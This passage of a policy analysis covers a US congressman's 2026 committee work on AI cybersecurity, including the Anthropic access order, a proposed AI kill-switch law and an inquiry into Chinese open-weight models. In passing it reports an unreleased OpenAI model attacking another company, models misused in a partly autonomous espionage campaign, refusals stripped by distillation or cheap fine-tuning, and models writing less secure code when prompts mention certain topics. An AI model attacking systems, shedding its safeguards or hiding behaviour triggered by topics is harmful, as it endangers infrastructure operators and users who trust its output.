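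Repairs can be slow even when a fix exists. In a November letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). Finding flaws faster with AI can't shorten maintenance schedules by much if operators have to keep services such as water running.

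Cable traced many of the problems to flaws in the products that operators buy, and he wanted the manufacturers to use frontier models to secure those products. Giving manufacturers access first is probably the most efficient approach, because they can fix a flaw once for all their customers, although the customers still have to install the update. For the operators, Joyce recommended cybersecurity grants to provide know-how and funding, and Cable called on Congress to pass the PILLAR Act, Ogles's bill to renew the grants for states and towns.

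Garbarino said that the systems in utilities and power plants "were never supposed to be digital", and that some of their vulnerabilities might be impossible to fix. He feared that hackers could go beyond stealing data to shutting off a gas pipeline or raising the chlorine in drinking water. A frontier model would be of limited help with a controller that nobody can patch, but it could still show the owner which equipment to disconnect from the internet, watch more closely or replace first. These measures cost money, and a list of permanent weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker who stole it.

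Access to frontier models is therefore useful but far from sufficient, particularly for small operators. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in September. The bill, which has sponsors from both parties, would create a $100 million pilot program at CISA to give critical infrastructure operators free use of frontier models. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) reports that the administration had proposed a separate pilot. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so $100 million would come to roughly $2,000 each if it went to them alone. The money would achieve more if CISA selected a few hundred operators and helped them act on what the models found.

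### Testing and guardrails, but no slowdown

At the Punchbowl event, Garbarino also said of AI, "I don't think we should slow down," but he thought the government should be involved in testing and that guardrails had to be in place. His reason was that the new models can carry out an attack when a user tells them to, as well as teach someone how to do it.

He did not say who should run the tests, whether companies should have to take part or what should happen to a model that fails. These details matter because a mandatory test before release would delay a model at least briefly. In one possible design, from a House AI bill described by Cybersecurity Dive, research centers would evaluate models' abilities and weaknesses and organize a public hackathon to test them. The bill would also renew the 2015 information-sharing law.

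Garbarino said that any national policy should include federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. He welcomed a proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The proposal would write existing federal AI programs into law and allow preemption of state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). A single set of rules would be easier for companies to follow. But if Congress overrode the state laws before agreeing on federal guardrails, there could be fewer guardrails in the meantime, which is not what Garbarino says he wants.

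He was also "very happy" that the White House had issued an executive order on AI and that it included CISA. Hendrix (2026) wrote in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the administration had hesitated over whether to release the order before publishing it on June 2. At the hearing two days later, Ogles said his subcommittee would watch how CISA turned early access to new models into practical guidance and repairs for infrastructure operators. The order gave CISA a part in the work Garbarino thought most urgent, after the agency had lost about a third of its staff.

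### The order to Anthropic and the kill switch bill

Ten days after the executive order, the administration restricted some of the models that Garbarino wanted defenders to have. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for anyone who was not a US national, and on June 12 the company announced it was disabling both. The government did not publish the order, which Anthropic described as an export controls directive based on national security authorities, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

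Garbarino neither endorsed nor condemned the order. In a statement to CyberScoop for *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*, he said the administration was right to treat advanced AI cyber capabilities as a national security matter. But he warned that its response should not unintentionally disadvantage American companies, allies or the defenders of critical infrastructure. He added that the United States, not China, should set the standards for trusted AI.

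Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, was much more critical. He accused the administration of an "ad hoc approach" in which political appointees made decisions that experts should have made, and companies had to guess how to comply. On June 18 Obernolte and three other House members, not including Garbarino, asked the Commerce Department to explain its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

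Anthropic restored the models on July 1. The episode exposed a weakness in any defense that depends on a model running on a company's servers, since the company or the government can cut off access at short notice. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, would partly solve this because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a utility has already downloaded. At the June hearing, Cable had suggested that American companies publish capable open-weight models, though his aim was to give businesses an alternative to Chinese ones. He wanted the models to have safeguards, but users can try to remove them, and NCITE had just shown the committee why that is a concern.

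The AI Kill Switch Act would explicitly empower DHS to order major AI companies to shut down, suspend or slow advanced models that the government considers an unacceptable risk to public safety or national security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the bill on July 23, after an unreleased OpenAI model had attacked another company. Companies would also have to maintain the technical means to comply, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes the power as one for certain emergencies.

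Garbarino's position on the bill is unclear. His June remarks, made a month earlier, could support either side. A shutdown power is a guardrail, and writing it into law could answer part of Thompson's complaint about improvised decisions. But an order to slow or suspend a model could take it away from the defenders who rely on it.

### The September 2026 report

On July 24 the House Homeland Security Committee announced that some of its members had joined members of the select committee on China in a war game about AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. On September 10 the Homeland Security Committee published a 103-page report on national security since the September 11 attacks, with a preface by Garbarino.

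AI is one of many subjects in the report. The committee says AI helps defenders analyze large amounts of data, spot suspicious activity, decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, comply with regulations and automate repetitive tasks. The committee also warns that attackers can use the same abilities to study targets, deceive people, search for vulnerabilities, and write or modify malicious code, all faster and on a larger scale.

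The report also covers lone attackers, who act without direction from an organized group. NCITE found that extremists are looking for unrestricted models, which gives some support to the report's warning about unsophisticated attackers. NCITE's findings don't show how many extremists have used such a model successfully.

Billy House reported that the committee expects the line to "continue to narrow" between tools that assist an attacker and systems that carry out much of the attack themselves. The committee had been following this trend for almost a year and had already described the 2025 espionage campaign that misused Claude as "partially autonomous".

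### The bills of November 2026

On November 18 the House Homeland Security Committee announced that its Republicans were leading legislation to strengthen and modernize DHS's cybersecurity mission as AI changes the threat (*Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection*). Garbarino issued the announcement as chairman, according to Targeted News Service, but that does not mean he sponsored the bills.

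The same day, Nextgov reported on three proposals in Congress that followed a series of technology outages. They appear in DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*:

- a board to review cyber and AI incidents, in a bill with support from both parties
- safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use
- stronger coordination between CISA and technology providers

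The three proposals may well belong to the committee's package, since their date and subject match its announcement, but that isn't enough to confirm it. The bipartisan label on the review board bill may not apply to the other two.

Each of them addresses a problem that had already come up in the committee's work. DHS's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major incidents and published lessons from them until the administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were looking into Salt Typhoon. In June 2025, Garbarino asked how much decision-making people should hand over to AI agents. Closer coordination with technology providers would fit Cable's argument that software makers are best placed to fix many weaknesses.

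When the committee made its announcement, Congress had less than seven weeks left and Garbarino's party had just lost its majority.

### Democrats take over in January 2027

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, so Garbarino will lose the chairmanship when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, after less than a year and a half in the post. The chairman decides which hearings the committee holds and which bills it takes up, and can issue subpoenas. If Garbarino becomes ranking member, he can still question witnesses and introduce bills, but Democrats will decide whether the bills get a vote.

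Garbarino's WIMWIG Act, the November proposals and the PILLAR Act will expire that day unless they become law first. The PILLAR Act has passed the House but not the Senate. Some of the bills' provisions could still pass as part of a larger bill. DHS funding and the 2015 information-sharing law both expire on December 11, so Congress will have to pass legislation. Michael Garcia, a former government cyber official, told Starks that Republican leaders might override Rand Paul's objections to a long renewal of the law.

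The annual defense bill is another possibility. The Senate's version would require an AI bill of materials for every AI product sold to the Defense Department. This inventory of a system's components resembles the software inventories that the subcommittee discussed at its first AI hearing in 2023.

Thompson's plans for the committee have much in common with Garbarino's. He agrees that AI can help defenders, and he wants CISA to support the secure development and use of AI. He puts more emphasis on resources, and wants to rehire at CISA, renew the state and local grants, and give more help to poorly funded sectors, above all water. He also wants to restore CISA's ability to coordinate across industries, which he says suffered when the administration ended an advisory council that brought companies and government together. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who is in line to lead the Senate's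 homeland security committee, also wants to reverse the cuts at CISA.

Geller (2026) writes in *What to expect from Democrats' cybersecurity agenda in Congress* that Republicans have largely ignored oversight of CISA, AI security and grants for local utilities, partly to avoid embarrassing the president. This is too harsh on Garbarino's committee. It held several hearings and briefings on AI security, and the House passed the grant renewal. The criticism is fairer on the cuts at CISA, since Garbarino has said little about them.

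Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's ranking member, has a more radical plan. She wants to split DHS's main components into separate, more independent bodies, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation*. She intends to introduce the bill in 2027, but President Trump could veto it, as he could any bill to rebuild CISA. Democrats will have more immediate influence through hearings and the budget.

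Before the handover, Ogles's subcommittee plans one more hearing on AI, on December 10, to examine how well the country could withstand AI threats, risks to encryption and major IT failures. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses: Rob Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos; Stacy O'Mara of the security company Armadin; Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition; and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group. Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes such as water treatment, and Lee and Bolton are well placed to say how much of it operators can repair.

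## The investigation of Chinese open-weight AI models, 2026

Garbarino and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, investigated why American companies were choosing Chinese AI models. Garbarino was arguing at the time that defenders needed American frontier models. The two announced the inquiry on April 29, 2026, and published a joint report on November 20.

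### Open weights and distillation

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a prompt. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send their prompts there. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them, train the model further on their own data and run it. The developer may still keep the training data and methods secret.

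Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that by March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

To distill a model, a copier sends it tens of thousands of prompts and trains a second model on the answers, as MeriTalk explains. This does not require access to the original model's weights, and it costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. Developers also distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

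Garbarino and Moolenaar accepted that distillation can be legitimate. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), they objected to distillation that uses fraudulent accounts, hides who is asking behind proxy networks, or breaches an American company's terms. They also warned that the resulting model may lack the original's safeguards. This is plausible because its developer chooses which of the original's answers to train on and can leave out the refusals.

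### One model, two ways of running it

An online furniture store in Ohio could use a Chinese model to answer customers and help its programmers. It could download the weights and run them on its own servers, or pay to send every message to the developer's service in China. These options carry different risks, even if the model is the same.

| Risk | Downloaded weights on the store's servers | Service hosted in China |
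|---|---|---|
| Data transfer | Messages stay on the store's servers unless its other software sends them elsewhere | Every message goes to China, where the authorities can demand it from the provider |
| Hidden behavior | The download includes any bias or trigger left by training | The same, and the provider can change the model without telling the store |
| Insecure code | Programmers have to check what the model writes | The same, and the provider also sees the code that programmers submit |
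| Later license terms | The store can keep its current version but may face new terms for the next one | The provider can raise prices, change the terms or cut off access |

Hosting the models in the United States removes most of the data risk and much of the license risk, but it can't remove anything the models learned in training. The committees acknowledged that a company hosting them in the country is much less likely to send its users' data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

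### The letters to Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash

In December 2025, Garbarino, Moolenaar and other Republicans urged the Department of War to list DeepSeek and 16 other companies as Chinese military companies, which would restrict the department's ability to contract with them. On April 23, 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Garbarino and Moolenaar announced their first two letters six days later.

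One went to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Anysphere had reportedly built its Composer 2 model on an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies publicly implicated in distillation. The other went to Airbnb, which had said publicly that it relied on Qwen because the model was "fast and cheap". The chairmen told Airbnb that companies adopting these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state".

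That claim was stronger than their evidence supported. They cited federal tests in which leading Chinese models repeated narratives approved by the Chinese Communist Party far more often than American models did. This would matter a lot in a news or education product, but it is unlikely to make a noticeable difference when an Airbnb guest asks for a refund.

The chairmen had softened their tone by late July, when they extended the inquiry to DoorDash. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes their letter, in which they acknowledged that Chinese models can be cheaper and easier to customize, and can make companies less dependent on a few American providers. They wanted safeguards tailored to sensitive uses and better American open-weight models. They were also examining whether American companies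 and cyber defenders had to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. The question about defenders followed from Garbarino's case for giving them access to Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and exploiting software flaws.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) that Chinese industry experts dismissed the request to DoorDash as politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

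Michael McCaul of Texas led a bipartisan group of members in the July war game, the week before the DoorDash letter. They considered what would happen to American infrastructure and security if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos. Such an exercise can expose gaps in a response plan, but it is not evidence about the companies under investigation.

### What the companies told the committees

All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that none of them immediately responded to a request for comment on the published findings.

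Airbnb said it runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash engineers had tested or downloaded models from at least six Chinese developers, IANS reported. The company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could switch to other models for most of its other uses almost immediately. Both DoorDash and Airbnb said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one.

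Anysphere's case is different because it sold the Chinese technology inside a product under its own name. The public learned that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's model only after an independent developer identified it.

Private companies may legally use Chinese models, as Slashdot noted in July. The committees presented the three companies as examples of a wider trend, so their answers can't show how common such use is across the economy.

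### The five findings

The House Homeland Security Committee published the 50-page joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which has a separate classified annex. The two Republican chairmen signed its foreword. Besides the companies' answers, the committees drew on classified briefings, roundtables with agencies and academics, and conversations with American frontier developers, who compete with the Chinese companies.

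The investigation's first finding was that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the United States but hard to track. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading site for open models over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one company may download a model repeatedly for testing while another downloads it once and serves millions of customers. Spending figures also miss use by companies like Airbnb that pay the developer nothing.

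The committees attributed the popularity of Chinese open-weight models to low cost, customization and performance close to the frontier, and said the United States had no competitive alternative. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. American companies publish open-weight models too, including Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron. But the three most popular models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter in October were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

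The third finding was that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The best evidence is an advisory of September 8 from the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI. The agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with their government's awareness. According to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026), the agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The advisory is good evidence that the campaigns took place, but it doesn't establish how much of the progress came from them. Chinese labs also buy training data openly. The committees cited a Forbes report that American data-labeling companies earn about $500 million a year selling it to them.

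Chinese sources support the fourth finding, that Beijing uses open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Chinese developers are losing large sums while the state supports them with investment and subsidized computing. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

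China's own interests may limit how much of its AI it shares. In July, President Xi Jinping promised to promote Chinese open-source models abroad, while regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced ones, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026). A restriction would hurt companies that want the next version, but Airbnb could keep running the Qwen models it already has.

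The committees found that the risks, including those to companies that use the models, are growing as the models improve. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. An ordinary test could miss this behavior, which is more relevant to a coding tool like Cursor than to a customer service assistant. It does not prove sabotage, since training a model to avoid certain topics could have accidentally made it worse at other tasks.

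The rest of the investigation concerns attackers' potential use of the models. In September an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US export restrictions, could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It was about as capable as Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The model initially refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, but that rate could be cut to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400.

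The chairmen concluded that people can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their own example suggests a gap of about five months, and in July the British government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for leading open-weight models, Hedlin notes. The gap may not have changed much, but even five months gives a water utility little time to prepare for attackers who have such a model.

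As an example of actual harm, the committees cite an attacker's breach of several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees also found a July tender in which the Chinese military required DeepSeek for a cyber training facility.

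These cases show that capable open-weight models help attackers. But they are weak arguments for stopping Airbnb from using Qwen, because criminals and foreign militaries can download Chinese weights whether or not American companies use them.

### Whom the recommendations would bind

The report makes 12 recommendations in five groups:

- **Build the American alternative**, through a national open-weight initiative. The chairmen also asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products.
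- **Know what is running**, with a standard for documenting where models come from and an AI bill of materials that tells buyers which models a product contains.
- **Share threat information and strengthen defenses.**
- **Impose costs on illicit extraction**, meaning unauthorized distillation.
- **Set durable rules and work with allies.**

None of these proposals has legal force until Congress or the administration acts. The strictest proposal on government use would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work under federal contracts, with a narrow waiver process. The government can do much of this by setting rules for its own systems and terms for its contractors.

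The committees would also keep the models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The restriction would apply to private companies without federal contracts, such as a utility that wants to use a model to help run its pumps. CISA generally cannot give such companies orders, so Congress would probably have to pass a law or leave enforcement to the regulators of particular industries.

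Neither restriction would obviously stop Airbnb from summarizing support calls with Qwen or DoorDash from using Chinese models in its delivery business, which is reasonable, since the committees found little wrong with those uses. A mandatory bill of materials would have affected Anysphere more, because it would have had to tell customers about Moonshot's model from the start. In November, the Trump administration was considering a broader rule that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models publicly.

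### Support, objections and the problem with a ban

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, backed the report. He told Smalley that companies and utilities would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. His point is stronger for utilities, since the public bears much of the harm if a water system fails. The investigation supports his point less in Airbnb's case, because Airbnb keeps its models on American servers.

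The software industry is more worried about losing access to open-weight models. On December 2, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had defended them for lowering costs across many industries. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter arguing that these models increase competition and let customers control their own data without depending on one provider. Open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

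These arguments support open weights in general and are compatible with restricting Chinese models in a power plant. Garbarino and Moolenaar agree with the industry that there should be more American open-weight models.

An outright ban would be much harder to defend. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) questions whether the government could implement a ban on open-weight models. Inspectors would have to find files that users can copy, alter and rename. Opponents could also challenge a ban on constitutional grounds. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects software source code, and they could argue that it also protects weights, though people cannot read weights as they read code. The chairmen's narrower restrictions avoid many of these problems because they regulate where an organization uses a model, not who may possess it.

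### Does the Huawei comparison hold?

The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about this equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace it. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* that the program still left gaps.

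The comparison with Huawei helps explain why companies adopt Chinese technology before the government decides what to do about it. It also applies to paid services, because a company that relies on a Chinese developer's cloud service could be in much the same position as a rural carrier with Huawei equipment. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) argues that China is repeating Huawei's strategy by giving model weights away and selling the products around them.

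The argument is weaker for downloaded weights than for network equipment. Replacing a model does not require work on cell towers, and DoorDash's worst case for replacing one system was six months. A company can also run the weights without letting the developer connect to its network, while network equipment usually needs the supplier's updates and support.

The chairmen point out that Chinese models are harder to trace than a carrier's Huawei radios, because a developer can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, as Anysphere did. This makes the bill of materials one of the report's best ideas. The $5 billion figure is a poor guide to the cost of replacing Chinese models. DoorDash's answers suggest that many companies could replace them fairly cheaply if they had a good alternative.

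### The DeepSeek order

By the time the report appeared, DHS had banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all civilian federal agencies. Moolenaar welcomed the order on October 19 in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order does not apply to private companies' own systems.

The joint inquiry probably had little influence on the order. In his statement, Moolenaar cited the select committee's separate 2025 investigation of DeepSeek and did not mention the inquiry with Garbarino, which had focused on private companies. CISA, which is part of DHS, had also co-written the September advisory on distillation, so concern about Chinese developers could have reached the department more directly that way. Garbarino's committee oversees DHS and he may have raised the matter privately, but no public evidence shows that he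 prompted the ban.

The order covers only one developer, so it does not implement most of the federal ban the committees proposed. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban in federal systems to all AI models from countries the law treats as foreign adversaries. Congress had not passed the bill when DHS issued the order, and Moolenaar will have to reintroduce it if it does not become law before the Republican majority ends in January.
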